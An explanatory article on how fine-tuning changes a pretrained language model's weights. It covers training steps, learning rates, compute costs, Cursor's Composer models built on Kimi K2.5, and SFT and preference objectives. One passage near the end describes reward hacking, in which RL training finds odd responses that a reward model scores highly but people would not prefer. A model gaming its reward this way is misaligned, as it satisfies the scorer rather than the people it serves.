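# Fine-tuning of pretrained language models: how it changes the weights and how it differs from the original training run

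## Pretrained language models and the training loop

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after its first large training run. Nearly every chatbot and coding assistant in use is a fine-tuned model. Its developer first trained a network on an enormous amount of text, then trained it again, for much less time, on material that shapes how it answers. Anyone who downloads the finished model can train it further. All of these runs repeat the same short cycle of calculations.

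### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models with public training data, code and logs. Five of them share a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. Given "The capital of France is", each of these five outputs 250,624 probabilities that add up to 1. To write text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

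The network first replaces each token with a vector, which in the family's 7B model is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 in this model. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It compares the vector at one position with the vectors at earlier positions and blends in more from those that match well, so the vector for "is" can take in information from the vector for "France". The second, a feed-forward network or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately.

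Both parts consist mostly of multiplying vectors by matrices. A standard layer has four attention matrices and two feed-forward ones (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). Training adjusts the entries of these matrices, which are called weights or parameters. The 7B model has three feed-forward matrices per layer instead of two. Each layer has about 42 million weights in attention and 151 million in the feed-forward part, which adds up to 6.95 billion over 36 layers. Two large matrices that translate between tokens and vectors add another 2.05 billion, so the "7B" model has 9.0 billion weights in total.

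After the last layer, the output matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the scores z into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A higher score means a higher probability, and raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the rest.

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch, the set of text sequences that the network processes before each update to its weights. For the 7B model, a batch was 2,432 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, or 19,922,944 tokens in total.

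The next step is the forward pass, in which the network computes next-token probabilities at every position of every sequence in the batch. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next.

The loss measures how far off the probabilities were. Language models use cross-entropy, which for a single position is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The loss of the batch is the average over all positions.

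The program then computes the gradient, which measures, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation does this efficiently by starting from the loss and working back through the layers with the chain rule of calculus, so a single backward pass yields billions of these values.

Finally the optimizer changes the weights. The simplest rule subtracts from each weight its gradient g times a small constant η, the learning rate. Adam, for years the standard optimizer, also keeps two running averages per weight, m for the gradient and v for its square:

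m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero. Dividing by √v cancels the scale of the gradient. A weight with steady gradients therefore moves by about η per step whether those gradients are small or large, but a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves. This means the learning rate roughly sets how far each weight moves per step. The K2-Horizon runs used AdamW, a common variant that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, with β₁ set to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95. For the 7B model, the learning rate rose to 0.0003 over the first 3,000 steps and stayed there through pretraining.

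Adam is no longer the only optimizer used to train large language models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used an optimizer called Muon for most of the parameters in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and for the main weight matrices in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), with AdamW for some of the rest. Muon computes the update for a whole matrix at once instead of weight by weight. DeepSeek rescales the update so that it can reuse AdamW's learning rate, and the rest of the training loop is unchanged.

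An epoch is one full pass through the training data. The term applies only loosely to pretraining, because developers repeat some documents and skip others. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion and deliberately repeated some of the better text.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some step, usually together with the optimizer's running averages. Every fine-tuning run starts from one. Large training runs also need checkpoints because training sometimes goes wrong. The K2 team saved one about every 250 steps. During the first phase of training its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. When the engineers restarted from step 199,500, the loss usually jumped again at nearly the same place, and the run got past it only after they went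 back to step 196,000.

### A worked step with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "moon". For the input "The cat sat on the", the network gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0 respectively. The text in the batch continues with "sofa".

Softmax gives "sofa" a probability of 0.245, so the loss is −ln 0.245 = 1.41. The gradient on the scores has a very simple form. For a single position the loss equals ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) minus the score of the correct token, and differentiating by any score gives the token's probability minus its target, where the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives this in a few lines. Subtracting the gradient from the scores, with a step size of 1, gives the last two columns:

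| Token | Score | Probability | Target | Gradient | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2.000 | 0.665 | 0 | +0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
| sofa | 1.000 | 0.245 | 1 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| moon | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0 | +0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

The loss falls from 1.41 to 0.60. Most of the probability that "sofa" gains comes from "mat", which was the most likely of the other words before the step. The change is far larger than in practice, where one step barely changes any probability.

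The table is also a simplification, because the optimizer can change scores only by changing weights. Suppose the final vector is h = (1, 1), each token has one row of two weights in the output matrix, and the row for "sofa" is (0.5, 0.5), which gives the score of 1. The gradient on that row is −0.755 times h. With a learning rate of 0.5 and the simple update rule, both weights rise by 0.378 to 0.878, and the new score is 1.755, as in the table. The chain rule also carries the error back into the layers below through the gradient on h, which *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) gives as the transposed output matrix times the vector of probabilities minus targets.

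The new weights also apply to every other text. If another context produces a final vector h′, its three scores shift in the same pattern, scaled by the dot product of h′ and h. For h′ = (2, 0) the shift is as large as in the table, and for h′ = (1, −1) there is none. So training on one sentence also changes the probabilities after sentences that were not in the batch. In a real network all the layers change together, which makes these side effects harder to work out.

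### Pretraining and base models

Pretraining is this loop run at very large scale from random weights. Starting from random weights is a convention, and researchers do test alternatives. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) uses the random start as a baseline for comparison with models already trained on procedural data. A model with random weights assigns nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so with 250,624 tokens its loss is about ln 250,624 = 12.4. By the end of pretraining, the loss of the 375B model averaged 0.98, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.38 for the correct token.

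A loss value is meaningful only relative to the text it is measured on. When the K2 team changed the data mix partway through training, the loss rose from 0.88 at the end of one phase to 1.10 at the start of the next, and the team warns against comparing the two values.

Pretraining data consists of trillions of tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and increasingly includes text generated by other models. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The larger K2-Horizon models were trained on 15 to 22 trillion, the two DeepSeek-V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also trained on images, on 45 trillion.

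Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, an answer is only one possible continuation. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, asked several base models for a creative solution to the problems of an overworked pre-med student. Llama-3.1-8B added another question about what the student should do. Gemma-3-12B continued the prompt as if it were part of an exam paper, with "There will be partial credit for good ideas that might just work". Coding prompts that ended with the mark that closes a code block often got no reply, probably because that mark tends to come at the end of a document in the training text.

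These results don't show that base models lack the knowledge to answer. When the researchers put five solved examples in front of the question, the base models often went on to make up further questions and answers. They had picked up the pattern but not where to stop. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) notes that a base model has no special token to mark the end of its turn. Researchers who study base models therefore phrase their questions as unfinished text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gave base models openings such as "My job is to" and classified how the models continued them.

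However, describing base models as only continuing web text is becoming less accurate. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* reports a test of eight base models on calling software tools. Six scored zero without a program that translated between plain text and tool calls, but the other two, both Qwen3.5 models, produced usable calls unaided. Training data may well explain such cases. Many developers now end pretraining with a stage called midtraining, which keeps the next-token objective but uses more carefully chosen text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning at this stage, and the K2 team included records of AI agents at work, already in chat format.

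### How much computation training takes

A training run takes about 6 × parameters × tokens floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, derives this estimate by counting the operations for each token. The forward pass uses one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, and the backward pass uses twice as many because it computes two sets of gradients. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, gives the same count for one matrix with n weights: 2n FLOP for the forward pass, 2n for the gradient on the matrix's input, which the layers below need, and 2n for the gradient on the weights.

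For the 7B K2-Horizon model, the rule gives 6 × 6.946 billion × 21.92 trillion, or about 9.1 × 10²³ FLOP. This excludes the vocabulary matrices. Including the output matrix would add about 15 percent.

The rule also ignores the part of attention whose computation grows with the length of the text. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) used a more detailed count for three Llama 2 models and got totals 12, 13 and 20 percent higher than the rule gives. The rule is close enough for most purposes, but the difference matters more when a run is near a legal threshold.

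Mixture-of-experts models route each token through only a few of their many feed-forward blocks, so only the parameters active for each token count toward training compute. The 375B model activates 23.6 billion parameters per token. Pretraining it on 15.1 trillion tokens therefore took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over twice the figure for the 7B model.

The same rule applies to fine-tuning, which usually uses far fewer tokens. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 calendar days on up to 1,024 GPUs. Everything after that took about 9 days, including repeated runs to find good settings.

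### Early history, 2018 to 2022

Before 2018, the best neural systems for language tasks mostly learned from examples that people had labelled by hand, which made large training sets expensive. In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT-1, which had 117 million parameters. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token in unlabelled text, then fine-tuned it separately for each task on labelled examples, with little change to its architecture. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 72.8, against a previous best of 68.9.

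Google's BERT followed in October 2018, in versions of 110 and 340 million parameters. It learned mainly by filling in hidden tokens within sentences, so it was good at classifying text and poor at writing it. To fine-tune it, users replaced the output layer with a new one for their task and trained all the weights. Pretraining the larger version took four days on 16 of Google's Cloud TPU machines, while fine-tuning it to record results on several tasks took at most an hour on a single machine.

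Fine-tuning in those years produced specialized models, such as one that sorted film reviews or one that found answers in a passage. GPT-3 weakened the case for such models in 2020, because a few examples in the prompt could often replace a separate training run. In 2022 OpenAI created InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow many kinds of instructions, and late that year it released ChatGPT, a fine-tuned model that the public could talk to.

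## What makes a training run fine-tuning

A training run is fine-tuning if it starts from the weights of an already trained model and changes those weights or adds to them. It can use any amount of data or computation and any training objective, and anyone can do the training.

Fine-tuning in this sense takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example responses. In preference tuning, it learns to favour responses that people or other models judged better. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own outputs and makes each one more or less likely according to its reward. Continued pretraining applies the next-token objective of the original run to a large new body of text.

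Many people use "fine-tuning" more narrowly. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes a company that gave a model further pretraining and then used RL to fine-tune it, applying the term only to the second stage. The broad definition is more useful for questions about the finished model, such as whether it kept the original's abilities and safety behaviour, because those questions come up whatever the training objective was.

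"Already trained" here means that an earlier run, or at least a distinct stage of it, has ended. When the K2 team went back to step 196,000 after the model's loss jumped, it started from learned weights, but this wasn't fine-tuning because the team was resuming an unfinished run with the saved optimizer averages and the same objective. Midtraining is a borderline case, and developers classify it differently. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, lists the stage that taught the model to handle longer texts separately from both pretraining and post-training, which is the training a developer does on its own model after pretraining.

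### Fine-tuning and pretraining compared

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a typical small fine-tuning run. The paper trains models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to plan trips with software tools. The table compares the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage of its 7B model with the pretraining of K2-Horizon's 7B model.

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
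|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | random | those of a trained model |
| Data | 22 trillion tokens of general text | 1,198 successful attempts at planning tasks |
| Objective | predict the next token | reproduce the attempts |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.000005 |
| Warm-up | first 3,000 steps | first tenth of the run, about 15 steps |
| Optimizer averages | start at zero | normally start at zero again |
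| Passes over the data | no fixed number | 4 |
| Length | about 1.1 million steps | about 150 steps |

The researchers then ran RL on about 1,000 other tasks, with eight attempts per task, five passes and an even lower learning rate of 0.000002. The 7B models needed 16 GPUs. Pretraining at the scale in the left column requires the resources of a company or a well-funded institute, but anyone who has a model's weights and a few GPUs can fine-tune it.

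Fine-tuning data can include the kinds of examples the model saw in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), researchers pretrained a model on problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then trained it mostly on problems that took 11 to 14. They kept 20 percent of the second stage for the easier problems so that the model would still be able to solve them.

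The optimizer's averages start again at zero because people who download a model usually get only its weights. At step 1, after Adam's correction for starting at zero, m equals the gradient g and v equals g². The update η · m / √v is then η times the sign of g, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the full learning rate, even where the gradient is mostly noise. Pretraining starts the same way, but its weights are random, so these steps can't damage anything already learned. A warm-up keeps the early steps small.

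### Why the learning rate is usually lower

Adam moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so over 150 steps a weight can move up to about 0.00075 at a rate of 0.000005, or 0.045 at the pretraining rate of 0.0003. Weights in a matrix with 4,096 inputs are typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size, which keeps a layer's outputs on about the same scale as its inputs. The lower rate therefore allows changes of up to about 5 percent of a typical weight, while the pretraining rate allows changes almost three times as large as the weight itself. Most weights move much less than this because their gradients keep changing sign.

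A high learning rate does less harm in pretraining than in fine-tuning because each pretraining batch contains many kinds of text. If one step makes the model worse at French, French text in later batches corrects it. A fine-tuning batch of 32 travel plans doesn't correct damage to the model's French, or to anything else it learned earlier. A short run on narrow data at a high rate can therefore overwrite abilities that took a million steps to build. Several passes over a small dataset at a high rate can also make the model memorize the examples.

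A high learning rate can fail to reduce the loss even on the training data, because the gradient gives the slope only at the current weights and a long step can overshoot the minimum. Take a single weight w with loss ½kw², where k measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is kw, so the simple update rule with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηk). If ηk is below 1, w shrinks toward the minimum at 0. If ηk is between 1 and 2, w jumps back and forth across the minimum but still gets closer. If ηk is above 2, every step lands further away than the last, and the loss grows without limit.

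If the learning rate is too low, the run ends before the model has learned the task. The best rate depends on the model, the optimizer and the data, and developers usually find it by trying several. A run whose rate is too high is still fine-tuning, even if it ruins the model.

### What a small run costs

Pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total, takes about 6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is 1.5 million times less. The number of parameters is the same in both runs, so this ratio depends only on the number of tokens. With three passes over the examples, fine-tuning would still take 500,000 times less compute than pretraining.

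The GPU time for this fine-tuning run costs a few dollars, while pretraining costs a few million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that Nvidia's H800 GPU, with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, works at 15 to 35 percent of that speed during pretraining and SFT, and that an hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. On those assumptions, one pass over the 10,000 examples takes 23 to 54 minutes of GPU time and costs between about 60 cents and $2.70. Pretraining takes about 580,000 to 1.35 million GPU-hours and costs $0.9 million to $4 million. Neither cost includes wages, data or failed attempts, which probably cost much more than the GPUs for a small fine-tuning project.

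### Prompting, merging and other neighbours

People often combine fine-tuning with other techniques that change a model's behavior. Prompting changes the input but not the weights, so an instruction has no effect once it is no longer in the input. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt alongside the user's question. Deleting a document from the collection removes its influence at once, but it is much harder to remove the influence of an example that has already changed the weights.

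Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, moved some behaviour from the prompt into the weights. Federico Cassano, who led research on its Composer 2 model, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that this was because some software tools are hard to describe briefly in a prompt. Training can teach the model to use them without such a description, he said. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, Cursor's infrastructure partner, added that prompting can improve a product only up to a point. Fireworks sells training services, and neither speaker gave measurements, but the argument is plausible for a product that uses the same tools millions of times.

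Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method that shows the difference between prompting and fine-tuning. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's next-token probabilities. This step is prompting. Fine-tuning begins when the program trains the model to give probabilities closer to those without seeing the hint.

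Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, for example by rounding each one to the nearest of 16 values. This can change almost every weight, but plain rounding isn't fine-tuning because it involves no training. A fine-tuning run can itself use low-precision numbers, as Cursor did when it ran part of the computation for Composer 2's RL stage with 4-bit numbers.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same shape, for instance by averaging them. The models being merged have often been fine-tuned, but averaging their weights is plain arithmetic and uses no training data or loss function.

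Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, whose weights don't change. This is fine-tuning if the student has already been trained. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 by distillation from its R1 reasoning models during post-training. A student that starts from random weights is trained from scratch, even if it ends up closely resembling the teacher.

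### Composer 2 and 2.5: fine-tuning at the scale of pretraining

In the examples so far, fine-tuning was far smaller than pretraining, but the reverse is true of Cursor's recent models. Cursor released Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, without saying that it was built on another company's model. Users soon found references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot confirmed the connection in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), crediting Cursor with "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" on top of Kimi.

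The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor compared three open-weight models and chose Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token. Cursor judged the candidates on their coding knowledge, how well they kept track of edits to a file, and how well they predicted the company's own code. It ignored their scores on agent tasks because RL can change those drastically.

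Cursor then continued pretraining on data that was mostly code. It spent most of the computation on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then ran a shorter phase with sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and a short SFT phase on selected coding tasks. Cassano described the next-token part as "almost sort of pre-training scale". The team also added layers, trained from random weights, that predict several tokens ahead and make the model faster to run. The rest of the network started from Kimi's weights, so the run still wasn't training from scratch.

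The last stage was RL in simulated Cursor sessions. The model made several attempts at each task, and the training program adjusted the weights according to how good each attempt was. Every weight could change, and no task prompt appeared twice. To check that the earlier stage was worthwhile, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It gave three copies of the model different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by SFT and identical RL runs. Copies that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after it, though the experiment compared only three copies.

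Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, Cursor's own test built from its engineers' coding sessions, while Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's test setup but 73.0 in Moonshot's, so the gain there may be small.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. Cursor started again from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, used Muon for the continued pretraining, and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one kind of synthetic task, the model has to rebuild a feature that was removed from a working program, and the program's tests check the result.

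### Where the compute shares come from

The figure for Composer 2 comes from Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, who was answering the charge that the model was just Kimi K2.5 with RL. Dataconomy quotes him as saying that only about "1/4 of the compute spent on the final model came from the base". eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) gives the same account and attributes the rest to Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead reports a quarter of the "pretraining", which would be a different quantity from the total compute in Robinson's quote.

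According to a chart caption on Cursor's *Composer* product page, 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute went to "additional training and RL". The chart has separate bars for Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's own training. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5* (2026) reads the two Kimi bars as 7.5 percent each.

The two figures are at least consistent with each other. Both models start from the same checkpoint, so the base model took the same amount of compute each time. If that amount is 1 unit, Cursor's own training took 3 units for Composer 2 and 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.7 units for Composer 2.5, a little under twice as much, which fits a company that was scaling up its training.

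Both figures include continued pretraining in Cursor's own work, so neither gives the share for RL alone. The technical report doesn't break down the computation by stage. It's also unclear from the statements whether "compute" means FLOP, GPU-hours or money, and RL's share can differ a lot depending on the measure. RL involves generating text, which uses GPUs less efficiently than ordinary training, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for RL. If RL ran at 10 percent of peak speed and pretraining at 25 percent, and both used the same number of FLOP, RL would account for 71 percent of the GPU-hours.

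It is also unclear which compute Cursor counted as RL. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) separates the compute for generating attempts, scoring them and updating the weights, and recommends that papers report how much went to each. According to Cassano, a well-optimized system needs a third as many GPUs for generation as for training, which also has to run the backward pass. Dzhulgakov described the conventional allocation as two thirds for generation and one third for training.

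Leaving out generation lowers Cursor's share of the compute behind Composer 2, but the share stays large even on the extreme assumption that all 3 of Cursor's units were RL. At Cassano's ratio, 2.25 of those units went into changing weights, which is 69 percent of the remaining total when the base's 1 unit is included. At the conventional ratio, 1 unit did, the same as the whole base. Cursor had an obvious interest in a high number, and nobody outside the company has published a check, but the published recipe and Moonshot's description both point to a very large run.

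### Post-training at other developers

Composer's shares are much higher than those of models from a little over a year earlier. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train in 2024. Post-training used 5,000 (0.2 percent), and the extension to longer texts used 119,000 (4 percent). The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model of 2025 trained for 9 days after its base model was finished, about 16 percent of the calendar time. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, which covers the model before Composer 2, reports that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model, and so more than half of the total.

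| Model | Share after the base model | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3 32B | about 16% | calendar days |
| Composer 1.5 | over 50% | compute, unit not stated |
| Composer 2 | about 75% | compute, unit not stated |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% | compute, unit not stated |

The table shows a direction more than a growth rate, because the units differ and the last two rows include continued pretraining. Other sources describe the same trend. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from larger pretraining runs to large amounts of RL on models that are already pretrained. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more into post-training. It adds that post-training is difficult to scale because doing so takes many experiments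 and a lot of high-quality data.

All these shares are for finished models. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models, including both pretraining and post-training, accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 percent and 12.3 percent. The rest went into experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A laboratory could therefore spend a large part of its budget on post-training research even if post-training were a small part of each final run.

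The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) varies with the total budget in two 2026 papers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compared starting RL from earlier and later pretraining checkpoints, with model size and total compute held fixed in each comparison. With small budgets, it was best to spend most of the compute on pretraining, but the best share for RL rose as the budget grew. In the simplified mathematical setting of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share when all three training stages compete for compute.

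Neither study describes Cursor's position very well, because Moonshot had already paid for the base model and Cursor only had to decide how much training to add. An 85 percent share may be sensible for a company that starts from a free model but wasteful for one that pays for every stage.

### Which differences are essential

Composer shows that fine-tuning does not have to be small, and that most of its other contrasts with pretraining are not essential either. Its continued pretraining stage used the next-token objective and a large body of text, and its RL stage never repeated a prompt, so fine-tuning does not require a new objective, a small dataset or several passes over the data. A new optimizer state and a low learning rate are sensible for most fine-tuning runs, but a developer who has the optimizer's saved averages can reload them and can also choose a higher learning rate.

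Dividing training into separate stages is also a convention. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares the usual sequence of stages with unified training, which has no clean boundary between next-token training and RL. Both still start from the same pretrained model. On a generalization test with puzzles about 12 people, unified training gave the best results at almost every compute budget.

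The one essential difference is that fine-tuning starts from learned weights instead of random ones. The second run's share of the compute doesn't measure how much of the original model survives. Knowledge from the first run can persist through a very long second one, or a short run with a high learning rate can destroy it. So even if a company used 99 percent of the compute itself, its model could still retain much of the original, though calling it a fine-tuned version of someone else's model might seem misleading. Cassano said that starting from an open model let Cursor give users a useful product much sooner than building up from pretraining would have, so the inherited weights clearly contributed a lot.

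In May 2026 Cursor said that it was training its next model, a much larger one, from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Much of the data and many of the techniques may be the same as for Composer 2.5, but the new model's first run is pretraining, and only the later stages will be fine-tuning.

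## The data and objectives used in fine-tuning

The loss determines which of the model's probabilities each training step raises or lowers, so fine-tuning on the same prompts with different losses can produce very different models. The question "What is 17 × 24?" (the answer is 408) is enough to compare the main methods.

In the formulas below, x is a prompt and y is a response made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T. π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole response, the product of its next-token probabilities. π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the original model, whose weights stay fixed.

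### Continued pretraining

One training example is a passage of text with no division into prompt and response. The loss is the cross-entropy from pretraining, averaged over all T tokens:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model learns the facts, vocabulary and style of the new text roughly in proportion to how often they occur. Training on a page with the line "17 × 24 = 408" makes the model more likely to continue "17 × 24 =" with "408", but does little to teach it to answer questions.

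Continued pretraining usually takes billions of tokens. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) starts from a version of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that had already undergone continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens, 60 percent Arabic and 40 percent English. Olmo 3's midtraining, which has the same objective, used 100 billion tokens.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In SFT, one example is a prompt with a response to imitate, such as "What is 17 × 24?" with "It is 408." The loss is again cross-entropy, but only over the response:

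L = −Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The network reads the prompt, but the training program multiplies the loss on the prompt's tokens by zero, because the model should learn to answer questions, not to write them. In longer conversations, this mask also covers the user's later messages and the output of software tools. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) counted the loss on 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion SFT tokens in *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon.

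Suppose the model gives the five tokens of the example response these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.20 | 1.61 | +0.80 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 | +0.10 |
| 408 | 0.50 | 0.69 | +0.50 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | +0.20 |
| end of turn | 0.90 | 0.11 | +0.10 |

The push on each token is 1 minus the probability the model gave it, as in the earlier three-token example. "It" gets the largest push, although the word has nothing to do with arithmetic, because the model would probably have opened with something else, such as "17 × 24 =". SFT therefore teaches wording along with content, and it pushes hardest on the tokens the model was least likely to write.

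That can be wasteful or even harmful. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) multiplied each token's loss by the probability that the original model gave to that token, so "It" would count for 0.2 and "is" for 0.9. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions. Its average accuracy on three medical tests rose from 31.4 percent to 33.4 with ordinary SFT and to 35.8 with this weighting. But an unlikely token may be what the model needs to learn. The paper notes that the weighting can suppress useful updates in specialized fields, and offers a second rule based on how high a token ranks.

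General-purpose SFT datasets have grown much larger since 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a mix of 939,104 prompts, and its successor Olmo 3 used about 2.27 million examples for its 7B reasoning model. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists 5.27 million examples, and Rufus-Air's mix, also from 2026, has 9.01 million. Datasets for a single task can still be small, like the 1,198 planning attempts in the earlier comparison with pretraining.

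The growth was possible because models now write most of the responses. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write its responses. Chang and colleagues took all their data from 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers by DeepSeek-R1 and other models.

The SFT loss is a poor guide to when training should stop. On Rufus-Air, it fell from 0.42 at the end of the first pass over the data to 0.34 at the end of the third, but test scores levelled off within the first pass. The InstructGPT team trained for 16 passes. Loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass, but human ratings kept improving with more.

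### Preference tuning with a reward model

People often find it easier to compare two responses than to write a good one, so fine-tuning can use preference examples. Each contains a prompt, a preferred response y_w (such as "It is 408."), and a rejected response y_l (such as "It is 398.").

InstructGPT's developers first used such comparisons to train a reward model, a language model whose output layer produces a single number r(x, y) for the whole response. Its loss on one pair is

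L = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This loss treats σ of the difference between the two rewards as the probability that a person prefers y_w, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. If y_w has a reward of 2 and the other response has a reward of 1, that probability is σ(1) = 0.73. Training raises the reward of y_w relative to the other response's, most strongly when y_w has the lower reward. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the loss unchanged, so only the differences between rewards matter.

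Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked 4 to 9 responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The contractors agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons, which limits how often any reward model could match an individual contractor's choices.

The last stage was RL on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and training maximized

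E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over prompts and over responses the model itself samples. The second term is the KL penalty, with

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y | x) ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

π₀ here is the model after SFT. The KL divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as they move apart. If the original gave 408 and 398 a probability of 0.5 each and the new model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.37. The constant β sets how much reward a given amount of movement must earn.

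The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, training can find strange responses that score highly but no person would prefer, a failure known as reward hacking. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the model from always producing the same high-scoring answer. But training measures the divergence only on responses to training prompts, so the penalty doesn't directly limit changes on other prompts.

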